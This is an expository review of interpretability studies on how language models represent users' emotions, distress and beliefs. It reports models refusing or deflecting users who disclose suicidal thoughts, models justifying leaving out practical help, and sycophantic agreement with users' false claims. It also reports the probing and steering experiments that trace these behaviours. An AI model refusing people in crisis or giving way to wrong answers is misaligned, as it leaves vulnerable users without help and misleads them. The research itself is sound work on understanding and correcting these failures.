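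Another message tests whether the vectors depend on more than the current word. A user who has been married for ten years says things have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then mentions throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow and asks what to do. In early layers, the readings differ at the word "hard" or "good" and hardly at all afterwards. In late layers, the "happy" vector remains higher in the good version while the model processes the identical description of the party that follows, and the difference is pronounced at the handoff token.

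The researchers suggest that Claude is preparing to celebrate with one couple and to be more careful with the other. But the user is presumably happier when the marriage is going well, so a vector that tracked only the user's mood would give the same result. The anniversary message distinguishes the effect of context from that of wording, but it doesn't show whether the vector represents the user's emotion or the reply's. It might if both users asked only how much ice to buy for fifty guests, because the replies could then be similar even though the users' moods differed.

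If the model doesn't keep a person's emotion active at every token, attention can still retrieve it from earlier in the conversation. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) found some evidence of this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. When the model replied to an emotional message, each emotion-related token in the message received 1.89 times as much attention as the message's other tokens. This extra attention was concentrated in layers 10 to 15, which overlap with the layers where emotion was easiest to read. But the whole message received only 5.8% of the model's attention, and attention to a word doesn't prove that the word affected the reply.

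### The Tylenol message

In the hardest message to interpret, a user says they feel "really great" after taking Tylenol, all their pain is gone, and they want help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, in the other. Early layers show no systematic difference at the digit that changes. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the higher dose, even on the user's tokens, and the difference peaks at the handoff token.

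Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vector's activity on the user's tokens as an assessment of the situation, and its activity at the handoff token as preparation for a concerned reply. The vector can't be tracking how the user feels, because the user is equally cheerful in both versions. It doesn't simply track the reply either, because its activity rises before the user has finished writing, and a good reply to an overdose would be urgent and concerned rather than terrified.

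This is plausible, but the model could also have begun preparing the reply while processing the user's message. Or the vector may represent how people usually feel in such a situation. The researchers built it from stories about terrified characters, and a character who has taken a dangerous overdose would often be terrified. The vector might even represent the fear the user would feel after learning what 8,000 mg can do.

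Changing the task could help decide between these explanations. Someone might ask Claude to translate the same sentences into Spanish for a pharmacy course. The text would still describe a dangerous dose, but nobody would be in danger and the reply would be a plain translation. If the "terrified" vector still rose on the sentences about the dose, it would probably track the situation they describe. If it rose only when Claude had to answer the user, the planned reply would be a better explanation.

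The same ambiguity affects the eight-message test. The users with chest pains, a risky investment and a long night drive are unworried, but their situations are worrying. A reading at the end of their messages may reflect the danger rather than their mood, so a low correlation with the reading at the handoff token doesn't necessarily measure how the user's emotion relates to the Assistant's.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

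The story vectors don't distinguish between the people in a conversation, so the researchers built another set from dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. The researchers averaged the activations separately for each speaker's turns and each speaker's emotion. This gave four vectors for every emotion:

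| | The human's emotion | The Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| During the human's turn | present speaker | other speaker |
| During the Assistant's turn | other speaker | present speaker |

The two *present-speaker* vectors for an emotion were very similar to each other, and so were the two *other-speaker* vectors. For instance, the vector for an angry human during the human's turn was much like the vector for an angry Assistant during the Assistant's turn. But present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Noise is an unlikely explanation because, although most pairs of directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, the same method produced very similar vectors whenever the speakers' roles matched.

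The model apparently tracks who is speaking and who is not, without using separate directions for the user and the Assistant. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story told by the Assistant.

This offers another explanation for the correlation of 0.11. The story vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones. At the handoff token, the present speaker changes from the user to the Assistant, so the story vectors would give a different reading even if the model's estimate of the user's emotion hadn't changed. That estimate could still be present at the handoff token along the other-speaker vectors. Reading those vectors for the eight messages would test this directly.

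The "loving" result also calls for some caution. The story vectors and the present-speaker vectors agreed fairly well across the implicitly emotional scenarios from the start of the paper, with an average R² of 0.66, but they agreed much less for "loving" and "calm". Those two emotions provide much of the evidence that Claude prepares a caring or composed reply. The researchers suggest that they may look different in dialogue than in stories.

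### Recognising an emotion and reacting to it

The paper's appendix suggests that an other-speaker vector represents what the other person feels and also contains part of a reaction. The researchers gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply with vectors of both kinds.

| Emotion | Reply with the present-speaker vector | Reply with the other-speaker vector |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | doesn't know what to do and begs for help | tells the user they are safe |
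| Nervous | hesitates over whether to say anything | tells the user not to worry and offers help |
| Angry | makes a confused, confrontational outburst | apologises for the inconvenience |
| Surprised | expresses confusion about an email address | welcomes the user to a luxury car dealership |

The replies to fear, nervousness and anger are what one would expect if Claude believed the user felt that way. Other replies, like the car dealership one, make little sense.

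The angles between the vectors show a similar pattern. The present-speaker vectors closest to the "other speaker is angry" vector are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. For a frightened other speaker, the closest include "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "paranoid" and "afraid", so the model may represent both a protective reaction and shared fear. Some matches are odd, such as "disgusted" and "horrified" for a happy other speaker.

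Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47), as when someone responds calmly to a person who is panicking. The two speakers' valences were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.07).

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the dialogues could have produced these links. They chose the two emotions at random, but Claude may have written unusual combinations less well. If the Assistant sounds slightly apologetic whenever the human is angry, regardless of its assigned emotion, the average for an angry human will include some of the "sorry" direction. As with the faulty distress probe, steering with this average could then produce an apology even if recognising anger had no effect on the reply. Removing the present-speaker directions and steering again would show whether Claude still apologises.

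### The search for a lasting emotion

The dismissed employee is still sad while typing a dry legal question about notice periods. A vector that tracks the most relevant emotion at each token may miss this sadness. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that would detect a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when it had no bearing on the current words. They trained the probe on five kinds of text, each with an introduction describing how the character felt.

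| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story featuring a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

The probe seemed to work, since guessing among the 15 emotions would be right about 7% of the time. However, it did worst on neutral topics, which are closest to the question about notice periods. The researchers then ran it on many ordinary documents. Scores were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. For instance, it might have detected traces of the introduction that attention had copied into the later text.

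This failure is compatible with Claude keeping a lasting record of a person's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the record may take a form that a linear probe can't read. It might also be in the keys and values that attention uses, where the model could retrieve it when needed.

The researchers also built vectors for hidden emotions, using dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. These vectors were most active when someone denied or played down an emotion that the situation implied, for example by saying "I am not angry". In one test, a character named David had just lost his grandmother. In the unsteered reply, he said he felt lost without her. When the researchers steered with the vector for hidden sadness, he said he was fine and just needed to be alone.

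The researchers call these *emotion deflection* vectors. They might help detect a user who insists that everything is fine after losing a job. But they were also active on some strongly positive messages, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so several groups looked for similar vectors in open models during 2026. They mostly tested how the emotions relate to one another rather than whether the model separates the user's emotion from the emotion of the reply.

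*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the closest replication. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the original instructions and used them to build the 171 vectors in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Similar emotions again grouped together, and the main axis correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only with the full set of emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Much of the structure was already present in the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer, so part of it probably comes from associations between words.

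Hollowell left out the steering experiments and the experiments on the Assistant. The results for individual tokens, including the anniversary and Tylenol messages, also have not been replicated in Gemma. Hollowell tested the twelve emotional messages from the start of the original paper, reading the vectors at the last user token. The expected emotion never ranked highest. Each vector had its own baseline, and after Hollowell subtracted it, the expected emotion was among the top 15 for all twelve messages. Hollowell treats this only as a clue, because the correction came after the original test failed. Baselines like these are also a reason to check how much of the 0.87 in Claude reflects the particular message.

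The eight-message test relies on one period and one colon per message, and readings at single tokens may be unreliable in another way. When Hollowell searched ordinary text for the token that most strongly activated each vector, 53% of these tokens were numbers, punctuation, function words or blank space. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the vectors were better at finding emotional passages than at locating the emotion within them.

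van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using nine stories per emotion from each model. They studied only valence and arousal, and did no steering. At the best layers, the correlation with valence reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the result for Claude. The best layer varied a great deal, however. Valence emerged in the second half of Apertus but peaked early in Gemma and then faded, so a layer two-thirds of the way through would be a poor choice for Gemma. Arousal depended on the stories. It reached 0.45 with those written by Gemma and no more than 0.21 with those written by Apertus.

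Two other studies focus on geometry. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found that 21 emotions had nearly the same relationships to one another in five small models. This may be because the models learned from similar human language. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found emotions arranged by valence and arousal in three more models. A model could have this arrangement whether it used the emotion vectors for the user, the reply or both.

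Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did intervene, but on a different task, judging whether tweets were positive or negative. They removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models during this task. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was below 0.7 points and not statistically significant. These results concern how a model judges the emotion in a text, not the emotion of its reply.

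Bollepally and colleagues compared the emotions of users and replies, although they did not set out to replicate the work on Claude. They built directions for ten emotions from descriptions of emotional situations, then had Llama write short replies to 200 messages. The average cosine with the user's emotion was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies. The drop was largest for furious users, at 0.27. For grateful users, the replies had a slightly higher cosine than the messages.

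Messages from angry users may be especially useful for separating the two emotions, since the model tends not to answer anger with anger. But Bollepally and colleagues averaged over complete messages and replies instead of measuring the handoff token, so their results don't show whether Llama had prepared a calmer reply before it began to write.

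## User distress and the choice of a supportive reply

A warm reply can still be unsafe. Suppose the dismissed employee adds, "I don't see the point of going on." The model could reply gently and never ask what the employee means. For a user in this state, it matters both whether the model has recognised the distress and whether its reply addresses it, for example by asking if the person is safe or giving the number of a crisis line. The model can do either without the other, which gives four cases.

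| | Supportive reply | Unsupportive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Distress recognised | Asks about thoughts of suicide and gives a crisis line | Says it can't discuss suicide and stops there |
| Distress missed | Gives the sympathy and helpline number that it gives after any bad news | Explains the legal notice period |

The reply alone often doesn't show which row a case belongs in. A model that explains the notice period may have missed the despair, or may have represented it without acting on it. Sorting the cases properly requires a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on the reply, such as a probe on the activations before the reply begins. Most studies of distress infer recognition from the reply, so when a model represents distress but doesn't act on it, they count the distress as missed.

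### How recognition and support come apart

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and revised a list of criteria for each conversation, and three judge models checked the replies against them. In 35.3% of the conversations where the reply met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one required step towards getting the user help. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% of the replies still pointed the user to some kind of human help.

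The opposite failure, a compassionate reply that doesn't identify the crisis, was rarer. Identification is also hard to score. The clinicians agreed on it less than on any other part of a reply, because some expected the reply to name the distress and others accepted signs that the model had understood it.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), an open model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek help, whatever risk the user had mentioned, but only sometimes acknowledged the risk of suicide. But the odds that it named a specific source of help were about 40 times as high when the user disclosed a past suicide attempt as when the user expressed hopelessness. The disclosure evidently affected the replies, so a reply that doesn't mention the risk is weak evidence that the model failed to detect it.

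Models seem more likely to miss distress that users show through their behaviour than distress they state directly. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), replies improved the situation in 68.0% of depression scenarios, where users often named their symptoms, but in only 34.8% of psychosis scenarios. One simulated user described slamming a door and staring at someone through the crack, and models tended to treat this kind of aggression as healthy boundary-setting. Because the scenarios also involved different conditions, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from how openly users described their distress.

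In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding the user's distress constant. They had a language model play 30 users, each in two versions. Both versions became equally distressed over 16 messages and, in the last four, expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. One version also held a delusional belief, such as having a spiritual mission. In those last four turns, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to professional or social support 37.2% of the time when the user had no delusion and 8.3% when the user had one.

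In separate runs, the researchers asked each model to assess the user's distress before replying. Across the six models, 93.6% to 100% of assessments for the last four turns were "moderate" without the delusion, and 88.1% to 99.4% were with it. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the distress and fail to act on it. But the assessments show only that the models can recognise distress when asked, not that they did so in the ordinary runs, where they weren't asked. Asking also multiplied the odds that the four open models would direct users to support by 1.88. Nearly every turn received the same rating, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether the models judged deluded users to be in less danger.

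The failure isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was deluded.

### What probes of distress detect

Probes can measure recognition without prompting the model for an answer. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on four small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to distinguish social media posts about self-harm from other posts. The probes read the activation at the last token of each post. The best ones reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on one collection and 0.70 to 0.82 on another, which contained more figurative language. The best layer was always the last or second to last.

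The models wrote no replies in this experiment, so the researchers could not vary the user's state and the reply independently. The errors on the harder collection also suggest that the probes were partly detecting a topic. The false alarms were mostly mental health campaigns, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These posts use the same words as people in distress, but their writers show no sign of distress. A monitor built on such a probe might flag a nurse who asks how to support a patient.

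The direction that separated the two kinds of post also changed from layer to layer. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, while directions from the first and last thirds of a model had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38. A direction for distress found at one layer may therefore fail at another.

Bollepally and colleagues, who found that the user's emotion was weaker in Llama-3.2-3B's replies than in the messages, also trained probes to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words in the text and 10% for guessing, so much of the probe's success could come from vocabulary. This time the best layer was in the middle of the model, and accuracy fell towards the last layers. The difference may be because these probes read an average over all the tokens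 of a text, whereas the last token in the last layers is mainly used to predict the next word.

The researchers then compared each reply with the ten emotion directions. Gratitude was the strongest emotion in 85% of the replies to a grateful user, but devastation was not the strongest in any of the 20 replies to a devastated user. A good listener might answer despair with calm, but a model trained to sound positive would produce the same result. The instructions also told Llama to act as a medical assistant and reply in one or two sentences, which probably made calm replies more likely.

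Each message received only one reply, so the design doesn't vary the user's emotion and the reply independently. Nobody rated how supportive the replies were, so the shift away from devastation could come from both good replies and evasive ones.

### Do models overestimate distress?

In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) tracked distress over whole conversations. They cut 472 Reddit posts into fragments and sent the fragments to Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B one at a time, as if the writer were gradually confiding in the model. At each turn, probes read the last token of the conversation so far and classified the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. The researchers had trained the probes on other conversations labeled by a language model.

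The estimates were usually higher than the human ratings. Of the turns from posts that people had rated as showing no distress, the Llama probe classified only 17.6% as "none", 55.4% as "mild", and about 27% as "moderate" or above.

Star and colleagues interpret this as a tendency of the model to overestimate distress, but their method could also produce this result. People rated whole posts, while the probe gave a rating at every turn. The researchers had also chosen each fragment to contain something to respond to, such as a complaint, a conflict or an emotion, and a calm post can still contain an unhappy sentence. The language model that labelled the training data may also have overestimated distress, in which case the probe would have learned the same bias. Having people rate the conversation up to each turn would distinguish between these explanations.

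In one conversation, a 16-year-old writes that his girlfriend is pregnant and that he is stressed, and the probe classifies his distress as "mild". In his next message, he writes that he wants to do his best as a husband and father, yet the classification rises to "moderate" or above. The higher reading may reflect everything he has disclosed so far rather than the hopeful message itself.

As the estimate of the user's distress rose from "none" to "moderate" or above, the share of Llama's replies that taught the user something, such as a fact or a skill, fell from 35.8% to 8.3%, and OLMo's share also fell. The share of replies that affirmed the user's point of view rose from 28.4% to 59.4% in Llama but hardly changed in OLMo. Human annotators often disagreed about which replies were affirming.

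This correlation doesn't show that the estimated distress changed the replies. The probe read a position where the model might already have been preparing a comforting reply, and the researchers didn't vary the user's distress and the reply independently. Distressed people may also ask for different things. If a user writes only "I can't cope", the model has little to teach them, whether or not it estimates their distress. A better comparison would keep the request constant, such as by having a calm parent and a desperate one ask the same question about parenting courses.

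### When a model refuses someone in crisis

Some models refuse when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, as they would refuse a dangerous request. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) studied this in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. The models replied to 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a self-harm detection dataset and 243 posts about self-harm from X.

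A judge model decided whether each reply refused to engage. Replies that only sent the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy counted as refusals. The same judge recorded whether the reply named the risk of suicide or self-harm. A second judge checked for 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of danger or giving wrong information about sources of help.

Goel and colleagues measured recognition only by whether a model named the risk. Inside the models, they measured only refusal. They averaged the activations for 255 harmful instructions, subtracted the average for 255 harmless ones, and used the result as a refusal direction. They read the activations at the handoff token. None of the harmful instructions mentioned suicide or self-harm.

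The researchers did this in six open models, but only Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B refused often enough for a test on all three sets of posts. The direction predicted explicit refusals with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama. The researchers did not compare these scores with predictions from the text alone.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Goel and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position. In other runs, they gave the models a clinician-developed protocol for judging the level of risk and deciding what to say. This guidance lowered the activation along the refusal direction, so they also tried adding the lost amount back. The table shows the results for the Reddit posts.

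| Model and condition | Refuses | Names the risk | Has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, unchanged | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi, refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi, random direction removed | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Phi, guidance | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Phi, guidance with refusal added back | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama, unchanged | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama, refusal direction removed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
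| Llama, random direction removed | 30.9% | 74.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama, guidance | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Llama, guidance with refusal added back | 0.5% | 100% | 2.1% |

The refusal rates are high because the researchers selected every post that the model had refused earlier, plus an equal number that it had answered. When they generated new replies, Phi refused only 35.3% of the posts instead of half, so many of its refusals were not stable.

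Removing the refusal direction made both models engage more often, but their replies were worse. Faults became more common in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

In Phi, the guidance seems to work partly through the refusal direction. Without the guidance, subtracting the amount it normally removes along that direction cut refusals from 35.3% to 15.2%, while a random change of equal size cut them only to 32.8%. The result for Llama is less clear, because a random change reduced explicit refusals almost as much as the targeted one, and adding back the amount the guidance removed did not restore refusals.

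*Risk and Refusal* doesn't establish that recognising suicide risk and refusing are distinct inside these models. It acknowledges that its interventions don't isolate recognising danger, deciding on a boundary or composing a supportive reply. The closest evidence of a separation comes from the guided version of Phi, in which refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5% while almost 100% of replies still named the risk. But the guidance told the model to express concern about a possible crisis, so Phi may have named the risk only because it was following instructions.

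In the runs without guidance, removing the refusal direction also made both models name the risk less often, which at first seems to support the opposite conclusion. The direction may partly represent danger, since the researchers built it from harmful and harmless requests rather than from refused and accepted ones. A simpler possibility is that refusals often mention suicide as the reason for refusing, so removing the refusal also removes the mention.

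A further test on Phi supports separation. With a refusal direction taken from layer 21 instead of layer 16, refusals fell to 9.3%, but the share of replies that named the risk fell only from 49.8% to 44.7%, not a significant change. Refusals can apparently fall sharply without much loss of whatever makes the model name the risk.

The researchers also chose 20 replies that overlooked signs of distress, all from three even smaller models, and built attribution graphs for them. In the Qwen graph, features for suicide risk were connected to features for sources of help, but only weakly to the features behind the supportive phrasing. The researchers had to calculate that graph with a different Qwen model, and they examined no good replies for comparison, so it offers only a hint of how a model might represent the risk and still write a generic message of sympathy.

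### From representing distress to responding to it

A model may represent a user's distress and still reply poorly. Goel and colleagues tested something close to this. In one condition, the prompt listed signs of suicide risk that a classifier had found in the post, such as loneliness or hopelessness, but gave no protocol. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Faults became significantly more common in four of the eight models and significantly less common in none.

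The prompt may have caused some of this harm. It told the models not to mention the labels explicitly, so a cautious model might have avoided the subject of suicide altogether. Even so, the labels changed the replies without reliably improving them, which is hard to explain if the models lacked only recognition.

The clinicians' protocol worked far better, even without the labels, reducing the share of faulty replies to between 2.2% and 5.2% in all eight models on the Reddit posts. The models apparently needed instructions on what to do more than they needed a description of the post. However, every Reddit post came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, so a model that sent the same crisis message to everyone would also have done well. Adding posts with ordinary complaints about work would show whether the guided models were judging the risk in each post.

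A similar gap appears in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous clinical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model identified only 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers. These figures aren't comparable, though the paper describes the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points. A detection rate depends on how readily the model reports a hazard, while an AUROC doesn't. The model may have had the information but used too high a threshold for mentioning it.

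The same activations also partly distinguished hazards the model would report from those it would miss, with an AUROC of 0.814. This might reflect a developing decision about the answer, or the missed hazards might have been less obvious.

Models can also leave out a supportive step because they don't favour including it. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models its own earlier replies that had failed a criterion, each paired with an alternative that met it. The models could nearly always pick the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but they usually preferred their own when they weren't told. Such cases accounted for 85.0% of the weight that the models had lost on failed criteria. Some of the preference was for a familiar style, because the models chose the alternative more often when another model, rather than a clinician, had written it. But in about 39% of their explanations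 for not giving practical help, the models argued that leaving it out was right.

So a representation of distress leads to support only if later layers use it and the model also has a suitable way of responding.

A crossed experiment could build on the runs with and without the clinicians' guidance, which already produce different replies to the same disclosure. Researchers would need to add a distress probe, read it at both the last user token and the handoff token, and include calm messages that the model answers with crisis replies because its instructions require it.

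## The user's belief and the model's agreement

Researchers can vary a user's belief independently of the model's reply more easily than they can vary a user's distress, because they can change a stated belief by changing one word and can check the reply against a right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. The model might reply, "I think 18 − 12 = 5."

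The reply shows that the model agreed, but not whether it would have answered 6 if the user had just asked the question. The model might have got the subtraction wrong anyway, and the agreement is sycophantic only if the model would otherwise have given the right answer. The reply also doesn't show whether the model has represented the 5 as something this user believes.

Researchers usually find out what a model would have said without the user's opinion by running the conversation again with the opinion removed. If the user says 5, the model needn't represent anywhere the 6 it would otherwise have answered. Probes for truth are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained such a probe on a model's first answers and kept it fixed while the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. *Linear representations in language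 models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) derived a factuality direction from questions asked on their own, and found that a few exchanges about "opposite day" greatly changed the activations along it. A reading taken after the user has spoken may therefore reflect the coming reply rather than the answer the model would have given without the user's opinion.

### Genuine agreement as the control

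Vennemeyer and colleagues sort replies by whether the user is right and whether the model agrees.

| The user says | The model says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | genuine agreement |
| 5 | 6 | correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | incorrect disagreement |

A study that used only users who say 5 would compare sycophantic agreement with correct disagreement. Any direction it found might represent agreement in general, and a developer who removed that direction could end up with a model that contradicts users who are right. Genuine agreement is the decisive control because the user still states a belief and the reply still repeats it, but the model doesn't have to abandon its own answer. A feature for agreement in general should be active in both kinds of agreement, while a feature for giving way to the user should be active only when the model agrees with a user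 who says 5.

The one remaining confound is truth, because sycophantic agreement is false and genuine agreement is true. Incorrect disagreement helps control for this, because it is false but is not agreement.

The researchers used arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual statements. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody had offered an opinion. At least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct, and the model had to clearly favor the correct answer over the next-best one. They also added praise, such as "You are brilliant", to some replies regardless of whether the user was right. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor, which made praise for a subtraction plainly excessive. Other replies contained similar remarks that weren't praise, such as "You are not exceptional", so that a direction for praise couldn't succeed just by detecting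 remarks about the user.

They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The two directions began to diverge around layer 10, reached a cosine of 0.07 by layer 25 and partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Noise is unlikely to explain the drop to 0.07, because the same procedure gave 0.99 in the early layers.

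The classification errors show the same change with depth. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the directions mislabelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine and 5,072 of 10,000 genuine agreements as sycophantic, but labelled only 38 of the 20,000 as disagreement. In late layers, the first two errors fell to 749 and 579. The model apparently represents that the reply agrees with the user before it represents whether the shared answer is right.

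### What steering one behaviour did to the others

The researchers then added each direction to the activations of three models. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours is in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
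| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are causally separable. This seems right for praise, but for sycophantic and genuine agreement the experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. The results would look the same if a single variable controlled both kinds of agreement. Increasing it would make the model agree with false claims but couldn't raise agreement with true claims, which was already at its maximum. Decreasing it would reduce agreement with true claims and leave agreement with false ones near zero.

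A harder set of questions, drawn from common misconceptions, gives better evidence. In one, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with a false claim and 6.2% with a true one, so both figures could rise or fall. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 points and with true claims by only 0.1. Agreement with true claims could have risen further, since steering towards genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points. This difference would be hard to explain if a single mechanism controlled both kinds of agreement, though the effects are small. The researchers also didn't check in this test what the model would have answered without the user's suggestion, so some of the "sycophantic" replies may have been its own mistakes.

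These directions also come from activations recorded too late to detect a plan. The researchers recorded them at the end of a completed reply, after the model had processed the words "18 − 12 = 5" as its own. At one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC at the last token was 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for factual claims. Two tokens earlier, it was 0.68 and 0.56. We would expect this if the distinction appears only once the answer is in the text. Steering shows that the directions can influence a reply, but not that the model uses them before it starts writing.

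### From the stated opinion to the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B just before they answer four-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. The study leaves out mathematics because calculation probably relies on other mechanisms, but the subtraction example still illustrates its three conditions.

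| Run | Options | The user's opinion | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (B) is 5, (D) is 6 | none | D |
| Opinion | (B) is 5, (D) is 6 | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B |
| Swapped labels | (D) is 5, (B) is 6 | none | B |

Every prompt ended with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token had to be a letter. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the plain run and incorrectly in the opinion run. In the swapped run, the model's letter also changes, but because the correct answer has a different label. Anything that happens in the opinion run but not in the swapped run is therefore likely to involve the opinion rather than the choice of a letter.

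Chen and colleagues first used the *logit lens*, which converts the activation at an intermediate layer directly into token scores, as if it were the last layer. In Llama, all four letters scored about the same up to layer 16. From layer 17, the correct letter rose sharply in the plain run, and the user's letter rose sharply in the opinion run. They call this step *answer retrieval*.

The logit lens can't detect information that is not yet in the form of an answer, so they turned to patching. They copied the activation at the last token from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. If d is the score of the plain run's letter minus the score of the letter it changed to, the effect of a patch is

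recovery = (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_plain − d_changed)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. For example, if d is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or one half.

With swapped labels, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. In the opinion run, it began to rise around layer 12. Between layers 12 and 17, the plain run's activation evidently contained no answer to copy, since copying one would also have raised recovery in the swapped run. The patch must have restored the right answer in the opinion run by removing the opinion. Chen and colleagues call the earlier step *opinion registration*. The same order held in Mistral, where retrieval began at layer 18, and in Gemma, where it began at layer 28.

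### The heads that carry the opinion

Next they patched individual attention heads. Before layer 17, Llama had a small group of heads that mattered in the opinion run but hardly at all in the swapped run. After the user gave an opinion, these *opinion heads* strongly encoded the user's wrong answer but not the right one. Later heads mattered in both runs and encoded whichever answer the model was about to give. These later heads seem to retrieve answers in general, with the opinion changing which answer they retrieve.

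Replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output from the plain run reduced Llama's rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had selected questions that the model answered sycophantically. The signal was spread across more heads in the other models, where patching ten heads left rates of 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Switching a head off is cruder than patching it because it removes everything the head does, but switching off a single head in Llama raised accuracy after a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6.

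The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of Llama's ten most important heads were the same when the user gave an opinion by describing an answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of ten were also the same for trivia questions without options, and when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one.

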